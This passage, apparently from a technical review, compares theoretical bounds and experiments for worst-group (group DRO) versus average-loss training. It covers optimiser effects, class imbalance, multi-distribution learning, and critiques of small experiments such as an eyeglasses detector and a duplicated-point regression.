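Both worst-group upper bounds depend on the parameters staying within a bounded convex region, so the best values cannot be arbitrarily far from the starting point. The losses must be convex in that region. The loss on any one example must also have a known maximum, usually 1, which limits how much one draw can change the group weights. Gradients must have a maximum length, which limits how far one example can move the parameters.

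The algorithm must also be able to draw an unlimited number of examples from every group. A program can do this by reusing its training examples, but the guarantees then cover only the training loss. They apply to the average of the parameter values visited during training, whereas people usually keep the final values.

### The bounds for the same goal

At first sight, average-loss training looks faster by a factor of k log k. But its 1/ε² examples only guarantee a low average loss.

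Suppose some parameter values give zero loss in every group, and the smallest group has a share p of the training data. The average loss is at least p times that group's loss, so to guarantee that the group's loss is at most ε, average-loss training has to bring the average down to pε. This takes about 1/(pε)² examples. The table compares the bounds for 20 equal groups (p = 0.05), leaving out constant factors.

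| Result | Examples | With k = 20 and p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training, average loss at most ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Average-loss training, every group at most ε | 1/(pε)² | 400/ε² |
| Sagawa and colleagues, every group at most ε | k² log k / ε² | 1,200/ε² |
| *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, every group at most ε | k log k / ε² | 60/ε² |
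| Lower bound for any algorithm | k/ε² | 20/ε² |

Ignoring constants, the bound for average-loss training falls between the two worst-group bounds, so which method has the lower bound depends on which worst-group proof one uses. If the largest gradient times the largest distance from the starting point is 1, including the constants from the proofs gives average-loss training the lowest bound of the three, at about 400/ε², compared with 2,800/ε² for the better worst-group bound and 64,000/ε² for the other.

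The order changes again when the smallest group is rarer. If the smallest of the 20 groups has 1% of the data, the average-loss bound rises to 10,000/ε², while the worst-group bounds, which do not depend on group shares, stay the same. With the constants included, the better worst-group bound is lower than the average-loss bound when the smallest share is under about 1.9%.

These are all upper bounds, not measured training times. A method with a bound of 2,800/ε² may finish far sooner than that, so comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that one method is faster.

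The conversion from average loss to group loss also fails if the model can't reach zero loss in every group. In the earlier example with a constant output, average-loss training converges to a loss of 0.9025 in the rare group. Comparing how fast the two methods reach a low worst-group loss makes little sense there, because only training on the worst group's loss converges to one.

### Fewer updates with more work in each

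The bound can be independent of the number of groups if we count only updates. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, analyse a version of stepping on the largest loss that measures the group losses on a fixed comparison set and takes each gradient step on a single example. Its error after T updates is at most WG/√T plus a term for inaccuracies in the measured group losses, where W is the largest distance from the starting point and G is again the largest gradient. Ordinary average-loss training has the same WG/√T bound for the average loss.

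The extra computation comes from measuring losses on the comparison set. If WG = 1 and the target error is 0.01, the bound gives 10,000 updates. With a comparison set of 20,000 examples, the algorithm evaluates 200 million losses over those updates, while average-loss training evaluates 10,000.

A second algorithm in the paper updates the group weights exponentially and computes the weighted gradient on the full dataset. Its bound is 2WG√(log k)/T. Under this bound, reaching the same target with 20 groups takes about 350 updates, which means computing about 7 million losses and gradients on a dataset of 20,000 examples. A rate of 1/T normally requires gradients that change smoothly as the parameters change, but the printed theorem doesn't include this condition.

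Abernethy and colleagues also point out that mini-batches do not improve their guarantee for the first algorithm. A batch of 32 uses 32 times as many examples per update, but the guaranteed error after T updates is the same. In practice, averaging over a batch often helps by reducing noise, but the bound does not account for this benefit, which is one of the main reasons for using batches.

### A two-point example

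When zero loss is attainable, both kinds of training often converge faster than the 1/ε² rate. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give an example in which they can count the steps more directly.

The data contains two kinds of input, a common one, z₁ = (α, 1), and a rare one, z₂ = (α, −2α), where α is a small positive number. The rare kind makes up a fraction ε of the data. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input's sign is reversed when the label is −1. The model has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Because of the symmetry, it is enough to consider the examples labelled +1, for which the weighted sum has to be positive. Weights of (1, 0) classify everything correctly. A model that gets only the rare inputs wrong has an average error of ε, so an average error below ε requires classifying the rare inputs correctly.

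The perceptron algorithm starts with both weights at zero and adds z₁ or z₂ to them whenever it misclassifies that input. With α = 0.01, the first example is almost certainly a common one, after which the weights are (0.01, 1). The common inputs are now classified correctly, but the weighted sum for the rare input is 0.01² − 0.02 = −0.0199. Each update on a rare example raises this sum by only 5α² = 0.0005, so it takes 40 such updates to make the sum positive.

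If rare examples make up 1% of the data, drawing 40 of them at random takes about 4,000 draws. If half the draws come from the rare group, it takes about 80. The additional common examples don't help training because the model already classifies them correctly.

Three lemmas state this more generally:

1. A training set of about 2 log(4/δ)/ε examples contains every possible example with probability at least 1 − δ. Any model that fits this set perfectly has zero error on new data. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 880 examples.
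2. Stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of 1/(αε) steps to get below an error of ε, except with a small probability of order ε. The lemma uses the hinge loss, which penalises predictions that are wrong or only barely right, and it holds for every step size.
3. Focused online learning, their algorithm for the maximum loss, needs about 1/ε + 1/α steps, up to logarithmic factors.

When α and ε are both 0.01, these orders are 10,000 and 200. Sampling by the current loss turns a product into a sum because the algorithm has to find the rare examples only once and can then keep returning to them.

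The example strongly favours focused sampling, since one rare kind of input needs many updates and the common inputs need almost none. If the rare inputs had group labels, drawing both kinds equally often would work just as well.

### A game between a learner and a sampler

Focused online learning does not need group labels, because it treats each of the n training examples as its own group. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler describe it as a game between a learner, which scores well when its loss is low, and a sampler, which chooses the examples and scores well when the learner's loss is high. Each round goes as follows:

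1. With probability one half, the sampler draws an example uniformly at random. Otherwise it draws one according to its current weights.
2. The learner takes an ordinary training step on that example.
3. The sampler multiplies the example's weight by exp(η × loss / q), where η is a step size and q was the probability of drawing that example.

Dividing by q again corrects for rare draws, and the uniform draws keep q at or above 1/(2n), so the correction never exceeds a factor of 2n. The program stores the weights in a binary tree, with the sum of each branch at its base. With a million weights, drawing one takes about 20 steps down the tree and updating one takes about 20 steps up, instead of a pass through the whole list.

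After the last round, the algorithm picks some of the learner's past versions at random and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If the learner's total loss never exceeds a fixed limit C, whatever examples the sampler chooses, then after about n + C rounds, up to logarithmic factors, the vote is correct on every training example with high probability. The perceptron has such a limit on its mistakes when a linear rule can separate the classes with some margin. The guarantee holds because if most past versions misclassified some example, the sampler would have chosen it so often that the learner's total loss would exceed C.

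Ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of n × C steps for the same result. When only one example is still wrong, random sampling picks it once every n steps on average, and learning it may take up to C corrections. If n and C are both 1,000, ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of 1,000,000 steps rather than 2,000.

For losses other than the number of mistakes, the theorem requires order n log(n)/ε rounds of the sampler, although one step of the printed proof needs 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Neural networks have no general limit C, so the theorem does not cover the face-detection network in the paper's experiment.

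Sampling from k named groups uses the same idea but has far fewer options to explore, since k may be 20 when n is 20,000. The version of worst-group training that uses one example per update and needs k log k / ε² examples works this way.

### Why the rare class can get worse at first

A model trained on the average loss often learns the common classes first. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2022) shows that the rare class's loss can rise at the start of training.

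With two classes, the gradient of the average loss is the sum of a part from the rare class and a part from the common class. Write g for the rare class's part, C for the length of the common part divided by the length of g, and φ for the angle between them. For a small step size η, one update changes the rare class's loss by an amount proportional to

−η × ‖g‖² × (1 + C cos φ)

The rare class's loss falls only if 1 + C cos φ is positive. When the two parts are equally long, this holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. But early in training, C is roughly the ratio of the class sizes. At 60 to 1, the angle φ must be below about 91 degrees for the loss to fall, so even a slight conflict between the classes raises it. At 100 degrees, 1 + C cos φ is about −9.4.

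The rare class has little influence until the common class's part of the gradient shrinks, which happens as the model learns the common class. Francazi and colleagues expect this delay to grow in proportion to the imbalance. In their experiment with a ratio of 60 to 1, the model's accuracy on common examples rose to 100% within the first epoch, while its accuracy on rare examples fell to zero.

Another method scales both parts of the gradient to the same length before adding them. After about 200 epochs, the model trained this way had passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500 epochs. With small enough steps, this method provably lowers every class's loss as long as the two parts do not point in exactly opposite directions.

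This last condition matters for the constant-output example, where the model has a single parameter and the gradients of the positive and negative groups point in exactly opposite directions. Once scaled to equal length, the two gradients cancel and the model stays where it started. Equal gradient lengths can remove a delay caused by imbalance, but they don't help when any change that lowers one group's loss raises the other's.

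In worst-group training, a small enough step on the highest group loss always lowers that loss. But Group DRO usually starts with equal weights for all groups, which alone removes much of the early imbalance. A faster start for the rare group may come from these equal weights rather than from later adjustments.

Mini-batches put the rare class at a further disadvantage because they contain few of its examples. This makes the direction of its estimated gradient noisy, and scaling the gradient to the right length doesn't correct its direction. In the analysis of Francazi and colleagues, a class's loss of useful signal is inversely proportional to the number of its examples in the batch. If a batch contains 120 common examples and 2 rare ones, the rare class loses about 60 times as much signal as the common class. In their experiments, the initial drop always occurred with ordinary mini-batch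 training, and never when each batch contained the same number of examples from every class. Also scaling the gradients helped only in some cases.

They also found that the ratio of gradient lengths matters more than the ratio of class sizes. The two ratios are similar at first but later diverge, and a class can have large gradients just because it is hard. Fixed weights based on class size can therefore be right at the start and wrong later, which is a reason to adjust the weights during training.

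### The choice of optimiser

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) report in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that average-loss training is much slower on rare classes with plain gradient descent than with Adam. They explain the difference with a simplified model in which each class has its own parameter w and a loss of ½w², and training minimises the average of these losses, weighted by each class's share of the data.

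Suppose the shares are 95% and 5%. With a step size of 1/0.95, gradient descent brings the common class's parameter to zero in one step, but each step reduces the rare class's by only about 5%. Cutting the rare class's loss to 1% of its starting value takes 43 steps. A much larger step size would make the common class's parameter overshoot and diverge.

Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, avoids this by moving every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. With a step of 0.1 and both parameters starting at 1, it reaches zero in ten steps for both classes. If the step size stays fixed, it can then oscillate around the minimum.

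Kunstner and colleagues also prove a version of this for a linear classifier in which every example of a class has the same input, and no two classes share any features. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss of a class that makes up a fraction p of the examples is of order 1/(pt) after time t. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on p.

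Gradient descent therefore takes time of order 1/(pε) to reach a loss of ε, so a class half as common takes twice as long. Under the general convex bound of 1/(pε)², it would take four times as long, so that bound exaggerates the disadvantage of average-loss training for this problem.

The same formula shows why rare classes can also slow the decrease in average loss. A class with share p contributes p × 1/(pt) = 1/t to the average, so rare classes contribute as much as common ones. A language model predicts tens of thousands of words and word pieces, most of them rare, and together the rare ones can account for much of the remaining loss.

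In an experiment with GPT-2 Small, a language model, gradient descent made little or no progress on infrequent words, while Adam improved on both frequent and infrequent ones. Kunstner and colleagues also built a dataset of digit images, with 10 classes of about 5,000 images each and about 10,000 classes of five images each, marked with small barcodes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the data in rare classes. Each update used the full dataset, so the problem can occur without mini-batch noise, though such noise can make it worse, as in the experiments of Francazi and colleagues.

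Imbalance alone does not always slow gradient descent. When the inputs are nearly at right angles, the model can learn each example independently, and gradient descent fits all classes quickly. The theorem's setting also favours sign descent because each class has its own parameters. In that setting, a single very large gradient step would also solve the problem.

The optimiser matters in the two-point example too. If the perceptron rule uses only the sign of each weight's update, so that every weight moves by the same amount, one common and one rare example give weights proportional to (2, 0), which classify everything correctly. When 1% of inputs are rare, this takes about 100 random draws instead of 4,000, with the same sampling. If an experiment compares worst-group training with average-loss training under plain gradient descent, switching to Adam might therefore provide part of the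 gain it finds. Kunstner and colleagues found that giving rare classes more weight improved plain gradient descent, which fits this explanation.

### Minimising the maximum of many losses

When there are thousands of groups, or each example is its own group, even k/ε² is large. The lower bound applies to algorithms that learn about each group only through random draws. With a fixed dataset, an algorithm can also make exact passes through all N examples, and the bound does not cover algorithms that do.

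Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Inside the Ball*, study how to minimize the maximum of N convex losses. Earlier methods needed on the order of N/ε² evaluations of single losses and gradients to reach an error of ε. Their method needs about N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε^(8/3), and they prove that every method of this kind needs at least on the order of N/ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 20,000 examples and an error of 0.01 would take about 650,000 evaluations instead of 200 million.

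The method works because each loss changes by at most ε within a ball of radius ε around the current parameters, provided no gradient is longer than 1. Weights computed at the centre with one pass through the data therefore stay nearly correct throughout the ball. The algorithm takes many single-example steps inside the ball, then moves to another. About 1/ε^(2/3) balls are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which is where the first term comes from.

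Carmon and Hausler extend this to named groups. For N examples and an error of ε, their method needs about N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² evaluations, however many groups there are. Methods with adjustable weights need about k/ε² evaluations for k groups. With 20,000 examples and an error of 0.01, Carmon and Hausler's method needs about 440,000 evaluations, while methods with adjustable weights need about 200,000 for 20 groups and 10 million for 1,000 groups.

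This advantage may be only theoretical at such sizes, because the full bound multiplies its first term by a logarithm raised to the power 11/3. For 1,000 groups and an error of 0.01, that factor is about 7,800, far larger than the 23-fold saving. *A Whole New Ball Game* (2023) extends the approach to balls defined by other measures of distance.

### Neural networks

For neural networks, guarantees are much weaker because the loss isn't convex. Most proofs only show that training reaches an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero. Such a point may be a poor solution. In these proofs, ε refers to the size of the gradient instead of a gap in the loss.

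Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, analyse problems that minimise over one set of variables and maximise over another. Worst-group training is a relatively easy case of this because its loss is linear in the group weights. For smooth losses of this kind, their algorithm needs on the order of √N/ε⁴ gradient evaluations on a fixed dataset of N examples, and 1/ε⁶ when it draws new examples throughout. These rates match the best earlier ones Khan and Xu list for such problems.

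The standard guarantee for average-loss stochastic gradient descent is of order 1/ε⁴. For 20,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the three guarantees are of order 14 billion, a trillion and 100 million. These figures are too large and loose to help plan a training run. As before, the comparison is also flawed because a small gradient of the average loss does not guarantee a low loss for any rare group.

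## What proofs say about accuracy on unseen data

A model can fit every training photograph of a rare group and still fail on new ones. The risk depends on how many photographs of the group are in the training data and how many different models would have fitted them equally well.

The usual measure of the second quantity is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the models under consideration can label in every possible way. For example, d is 1 for a cut-off on a number line with everything above it labelled positive, and 3 for a straight line dividing a plane. If some model in the class is perfect, and training finds one that makes no mistakes on n random examples, the error rate of the model it finds is at most about d/n on new data, ignoring constants and logarithms.

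This bound is also the basis of an argument against fitting the training data too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler point out that a model with a training error of d/n has the same guarantee, up to constants, as a model with no training error. With d = 100 and 10,000 examples, d/n is 1%, so removing the last 1% of mistakes improves the guarantee by at most a constant factor, even though those mistakes could make up an entire rare group.

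### How a few rare examples can be enough

Suppose a share λ of the data is rare, the rest is typical, and we want an error rate of at most ε on each kind. The cautious approach is to collect enough rare examples to learn the task from them alone, which takes about d/(λε) examples in total. With d = 100 and λ = ε = 1%, that is a million examples, 10,000 of them rare.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that far fewer can be enough. The typical examples rule out most of the candidate models, and the rare ones only have to decide among those left. Write d₁ for the VC dimension of the models with an error of at most ε on typical data, and δ for the allowed probability of failure. Any model that fits the whole training set then has an error of at most ε on both kinds if the number of training examples is at least a constant times

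(d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε + (d₁·log(1/c) + log(1/δ)) / (c·λ)

The first term is the number of examples needed to learn the typical data. The second is the number of rare examples needed to choose among the remaining models, multiplied by 1/λ because only a share λ of the data is rare.

Among the models that do well on typical data, none has an error rate between ε and c on rare data, so each is either good on rare examples or clearly bad. The clearly bad models are easy to rule out because they make mistakes often. A model with an error rate of 1/8 gets about one in eight rare examples wrong, compared with one in a hundred for a model with an error rate of 1%.

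The paper's example is a face detector that checks for eyes, a nose, a mouth and skin colour. On typical images, requiring only some of these features works as well as requiring all four. Suppose the correct rule requires all four, each rare image lacks one of them, and each feature is missing from at least 1/8 of the rare images. Any wrong rule leaves out at least one feature, so it wrongly accepts at least 1/8 of the rare images. The correct rule makes no mistakes, which gives c = 1/8.

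Here d₁ is at most 4. With d = 100 and λ and ε at 1% as before, the two terms are about 10,000 and 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms, so about 13,200 examples are needed instead of a million, and only 132 of them are rare. Counting directly gives an even smaller number, because the rare images are enough once each feature is missing from at least one of them. With 33 rare images, the chance that a given feature is present in all of them is at most (7/8)³³, or 1.2%, so the chance that this happens for any of the four features is below 5%.

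The saving depends on two strong conditions: some model in the class must label every example correctly, and c must be well above ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler acknowledge that the second condition will not always hold. There is a gap between c and ε when a rule either checks for a nose or doesn't, but usually not when a model has continuously adjustable parameters, because moving its decision boundary slightly gives another model that is only slightly wrong. Without a gap, c equals ε, the second term is about d₁/(λε), and any saving must come from d₁ being smaller than d.

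The labels also have to be clean, or at least the outliers must be fewer than the rare examples. One remedy is to train on a random subsample small enough that it probably contains no outliers. This is expensive. For a single outlier, the paper's example uses 1% of the data and needs about 4,600 rare examples to begin with. With probability 97%, the subsample then contains no outlier and at least 23 rare examples. (The printed theorem promises half of all the rare examples, which a 1% sample could not hold, but its proof gives half of the expected 46.)

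The theorem covers any method that fits every training example, including average-loss training if run for long enough. It therefore supports fitting the rare examples, but it favours worst-group training only when average-loss training would stop before fitting all of them.

### When each group has a fixed number of examples

*Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* gives a separate bound for each group when group i has only nᵢ examples. The algorithms use each example at most about once, so the bounds apply to new data, not only the training set. The losses must again be convex.

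The simplest strategy takes one example from every group at each update and stops when the smallest group runs out. A second strategy draws from each group with probability proportional to its size. A third takes larger mini-batches from larger groups, so all groups run out together. The table gives the resulting errors for three groups, without constants and logarithms, where n_max and n_min are the sizes of the largest and smallest groups.

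| Strategy | Order of the error | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 1/√n_min | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Draws in proportion to size | √n_max/nᵢ | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Larger batches for larger groups | 1/n_min + 1/√nᵢ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Each group alone | 1/√nᵢ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The second strategy's bound is useless for the smallest group, since the losses lie between 0 and 1 anyway. The third strategy's bound is close to the one for training a separate model on each group, although it also requires gradients that change smoothly. Sharing a model with the 11,000 other examples can therefore leave the smallest group's bound only slightly worse, but none of the shared models has a better bound for that group than training on its 100 examples alone.

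The second and third strategies also change the objective. They multiply each group's loss by a factor that grows with the group's size, then minimise the largest product. In the third strategy, the factors in this example are 5.5 for the largest group and 1 for the smallest, so a loss of 0.02 in the largest group counts as much as a loss of 0.11 in the smallest. This hardly matters if one model can do well on every group. Otherwise, the errors in the table are measured from a target that allows the smallest group a higher loss.

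### What a majority group can supply

An upper bound that shows no benefit from the majority group might be a weak bound. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) proves lower bounds that hold for every training method. In this setting, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, the test data is half majority and half rare, and the only assumption is that the relevant probabilities change gradually with the input.

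If the two groups are the two classes, the error above the best possible is at least of order 1/n_min^(1/3) in the worst case, where n_min is the number of minority examples, however many majority examples there are. Classifying an input requires knowing which class is more common there. Even with unlimited majority data, and so exact knowledge of where the majority class is common, we would still need minority examples to estimate how common the minority class is.

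If the groups contain different inputs but follow the same labelling rule, the result depends on their overlap τ, which is 0 when they share no inputs and 1 when their inputs have the same distribution. The error is then at least

1 / (200 × (n_min·(2 − τ) + n_maj·τ)^(1/3))

where n_maj is the number of majority examples. With 100 rare and 10,000 majority examples, the sum inside the brackets is 200 with no overlap, about 300 with an overlap of 1%, and 5,150 with an overlap of 50%. Majority examples therefore help a lot when the overlap is large, which Chatterji and colleagues consider unlikely in real datasets.

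In the face-detection example, by contrast, most of what the model needed to learn came from the majority group. Typical faces narrow the choice to rules built from eyes, noses, mouths and skin colour, and labelling the rare images depends on the same features. In the setting of Chatterji and colleagues, knowing how to label inputs below 0.5 gives almost no information about inputs above 0.5. Majority data can therefore help a model learn features that both groups share, but not how to label inputs unlike those in the majority group.

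Chatterji and colleagues also tried this with convolutional networks, starting from 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dog photographs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points, while adding only cats gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. The main runs gave dogs more weight in the loss, and runs with group DRO led to similar conclusions. The evidence comes from one pair of classes in one dataset, but it is a good reason to spend a labelling budget on the rare group.

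### When the learner can choose where to sample

Multi-distribution learning studies how to spend such a budget. The learner aims for low error on each of k sources and may choose which source supplies the next example. Only new examples count toward the budget, not repeats of old ones.

When a perfect model exists, a simple procedure works:

1. Train a model on an equal mix of the sources until its average error is at most ε/2. At most half of the sources can then have an error of ε or more.
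2. Test the model on a few examples from each source, and remove the sources where it does well.
3. Repeat with the sources that remain.

With 20 sources, this takes at most five rounds, and each source keeps the model that passed its test. Training takes about d/ε examples per round and testing about k/ε. The total is of order (d + k)/ε, leaving out logarithms, so an extra source adds the examples needed for a test rather than those needed to learn a new task. Drawing a fixed number of examples from each source takes about dk/ε in total.

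Fixing every sample size in advance wastes examples because the hard sources have not yet been identified. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) builds its lower bound from sources of unequal difficulty that carry no information about one another. Suppose 89 of 100 sources need 100 examples each, ten need 1,000, and one needs 10,000. A learner with three rounds can draw 100 from every source, then 1,000 from each of the 11 it has not learned, then 10,000 from the last, or 31,000 in total. With two rounds it needs about 110,000, and with one round it needs a million. Most of the saving comes from the first few rounds, so collecting data in two or three stages may be enough in practice.

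When no model is perfect, the learner can choose sources using adjustable weights, as in worst-group training. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, give a bound of order (log N + k log k)/ε² for choosing among N models. They also give a similar bound for convex losses, which they describe as the first for group DRO's loss on new data. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* reports that the original analysis mishandled the dependence created by reusing examples. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao then revised their method.

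For k sources and a class with VC dimension d, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that (d + k)/ε² samples are enough, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) proves nearly the same bound and concludes that learning from many sources is no harder than learning from one, which is roughly true when k is at most d.

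The predictor in these results picks a model at random from a list. Zhang and colleagues prove that requiring a single fixed model from the class can raise the number of examples needed to dk/ε², which removes the saving. With convex losses, averaging the parameters gives a single model with the same guarantee, but this does not work for neural networks.

Noisy labels can remove the saving too. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies labels that are wrong with some probability below one half. With one source, a fixed level of noise changes the number of examples needed only by a constant factor. With many sources, the learner must either check its model on each one, which takes about 1/ε² examples per check, or learn each source separately, which takes about d/ε examples per source.

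The table compares the bounds for d = 100, k = 20 and ε = 0.01, without constants and logarithms. The figures for fixed sampling are for the best known methods.

| Situation | Sampling | Order | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model exists | fixed | dk/ε | 200,000 |
| Perfect model exists | chosen by the learner | (d + k)/ε | 12,000 |
| 25% of labels wrong | chosen by the learner | d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε) | 210,000 |
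| No assumption about labels | fixed | dk/ε² | 20,000,000 |
| No assumption about labels | chosen by the learner | (d + k)/ε² | 1,200,000 |

When a quarter of the labels are wrong, sharing examples between the sources is no better than learning each source separately, at least for these values.

### Networks that can fit every example

If a network can fit any labelling of its n training inputs, its VC dimension d is at least n. The bound d/n on its error rate is then at least 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

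Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler trained a face-detection network with 710,642 weights. If each weight adds one unit of VC dimension, which is only a rough guess, the first term of their formula would require more than 70 million examples for an error of 1%. The network reached a test error of 0.14% with about 246,000 examples. They had removed every image that an earlier network misclassified, so a perfect fit was certain to exist. The experiment may support their advice to fit the rare examples, but the theorem does not explain the low test error.

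The formula also does not distinguish between models that fit the training data. A network with no errors on 56 photographs of waterbirds on land may have learned what waterbirds look like or just memorised the photographs. Which of these happens depends on the optimiser, the starting parameters and the regularisation, none of which are in the formula. Choosing between average loss and worst-group loss does not settle it either, since a perfect fit minimises both. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO can fail on new members of rare groups when the model fits the training data perfectly.

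## Small experiments that concentrate the rare cases in one group

Little can be concluded about neural networks from the proofs, so the evidence for worst-group training comes largely from experiments. The simplest experiments put all the rare cases into a few groups, or treat every example as its own group, and compare worst-group training with average-loss training. The reported gains are large, but the designs often don't rule out other explanations.

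### The origin in nonlinear expectation theory

Some of these experiments grew out of a branch of probability theory. Ordinary probability gives an uncertain quantity one expected value. Shige Peng, a mathematician at Shandong University, developed a theory for cases in which nobody knows which of several distributions the data come from. It uses the largest expected value under any of them:

Ê[X] = max over θ of E_θ[X]

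where θ labels the possible distributions. Suppose an investment loses 1 a day on average in calm markets and 3 in turbulent ones, and nobody can say how likely each kind of market is. The ordinary expected value is then undefined, but Ê is 3. Mathematicians call Ê a sublinear expectation, because its value for a sum can be lower than the sum of the separate values. Two investments need not do badly in the same market.

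The overall mean of the data is a poor estimate of Ê because it depends on the mix of days. It is 2 if half the recorded days were calm and half turbulent, but a different mix could have given anything from 1 to 3. Jin and Peng (2016), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Maximal Distribution*, suggest dividing the data into equal groups, averaging each group and taking the largest average. They prove that this is the largest of all unbiased estimators, meaning those whose own Ê equals the true upper mean. The proof assumes that the group averages contain no sampling noise. Averages of small groups do contain noise, so the largest one tends to be too high, as it does in mini-batches.

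Lin, Shi and colleagues (2013), in *Sublinear expectation linear regression*, turned this into a way of fitting a model. They split the data into groups, usually by time of observation, and choose the coefficients that minimise the largest group's mean squared error. This is the worst-group objective, intended here for financial risk. They also prove that the fit's maximum error on the data is never higher than that of least squares and its average error is never lower, which follows directly from what each method minimises.

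In their first simulation, Lin and colleagues used ten groups of ten observations, with a different amount of noise in each group. Compared with least squares, the worst-group fit lowered the largest group error by 9%, from 6.61 to 6.03, but raised the average error by 24%, from 2.86 to 3.54. The squared error of its coefficients was also three to nine times as large. Lin and colleagues explain that the fit essentially uses only the ten observations in the noisiest group.

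They report much larger gains in their second simulation, where the average of the noise also varies between groups, from 3 to 5. But their least-squares model has no intercept, the constant term that would normally absorb such a shift, so its predictions are off by 3 to 5. An intercept of about 4 would have reduced this error to at most about 1. Their own method adds the largest estimated shift to every prediction, which can overshoot by almost 2.

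Shuzhen Yang, who co-wrote the paper, has since worked on a method that estimates a separate intercept for each short run of observations and uses all the data to estimate the shared coefficients, instead of minimising a maximum (Li and Yang, 2026, *Robust linear regression under latent group heterogeneity*). With runs of 20, the variance of those coefficients is only about 5% higher than with a single intercept for all observations. The method takes a maximum only afterwards, to estimate the highest intercept.

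### The eyeglasses test

Xu and Xuan applied the worst-group objective to photographs from CelebA, which contains 202,599 images of faces, 13,193 of them (6.5%) with eyeglasses. They chose 20,000 training images, 5% of them with glasses, and divided them into 20 groups of 1,000, with all the images with glasses in one group. They then trained a network to detect glasses, once with the average squared loss over all 20,000 images and once with the largest of the 20 group losses. They describe the network as having a single hidden layer.

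After 100 iterations, the paper reports an average accuracy of 74.52% for worst-group training and 41.78% for average-loss training. It also reports that the worst-group loss converged much faster.

On data like the training set, a model that always answers "no glasses" would be right 95% of the time. Both trained networks would do much worse than that, even the one that gained 33 percentage points. The average-loss result would be especially strange. To reach only 41.78%, the network would have to predict glasses on more than half of the faces without them, whereas the usual failure on imbalanced data is to miss the rare class.

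The test set may have had a different mix, but Xu and Xuan do not report it. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, always answering "no glasses" would score 50%, still more than the average-loss network's 41.78%. For that answer to score 41.78%, about 58% of the test images would need to show glasses. The "average accuracy" may also be an average over all 100 iterations, including the early ones when the network had learned almost nothing. In that case, the figures mix speed with final accuracy. Without the test set's make-up or the accuracy on each class, readers cannot tell whether worst-group training produced a useful detector.

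The loss curves don't show which method is faster either, because each plots a different objective. Suppose both networks start by giving every image an output of 0.5, so both losses start at 0.25. As in the earlier example with a constant output, a network can't get its worst-group loss below 0.25 without using the image, but it can still lower its average loss to 0.0475. The worst-group curve could therefore be flat from the start because the network has learned nothing, and next to a slowly falling average loss this would look like fast convergence.

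The step size could also matter. The worst-group algorithm uses a quadratic programme to choose the direction and searches for a suitable step length at every iteration. Xu and Xuan do not give the optimiser or step size for the average-loss network. If it used plain gradient descent with a small fixed step, 100 iterations may have been too few.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from taking a maximum over 20 groups. The 19 groups without glasses are random samples of the same kind of photograph, so their losses should be almost equal. The method therefore works much as it would with two groups, one per class. It changes the weight of the glasses class, which is 5% in the average loss and can be far higher in the worst-group loss. Anyone who can build these groups already has the class labels and could raise that weight directly. The experiment did not include a run with balanced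 classes, which would have shown whether the maximum adds anything.

### A line through 1,517 points

The same paper includes the full data for a regression example. The true line is y = 1.75x + 1.25. Of the 1,517 data points, 1,500 are three points repeated 500 times each: (0.15, 1.48), (0.43, 1.45) and (0.04, 1.59). The other 17 are scattered around the line with random noise.

Least squares minimises the average squared error, so the copies dominate the fit. Xu and Xuan report a fit of 0.4711x + 1.4258, which is far too flat. (The printed points give about 0.455x + 1.430.) Their method treats each point as its own group and minimises the largest squared error, which gives 1.7589x + 1.2591, almost exactly the true line.

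Duplicate points don't change the largest error, because 500 identical points all have the same error. Removing the duplicates also stops them from affecting least squares. With each of the 20 distinct points counted once, least squares gives about 1.83x + 1.19, which removes about 94% of the error in the slope without any worst-group training.

The remaining advantage of the minimax line is partly luck. The exact minimax solution is about 1.753x + 1.269, and three of the scattered points, (0.71, 3.17), (1.31, 2.91) and (1.48, 4.52), determine it completely. Small changes to the other 1,514 points would not affect it. If the last of the three had been 0.5 higher, about one standard deviation of the noise, the minimax slope would have been 2.20.

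| Fit | Original data | With one point raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
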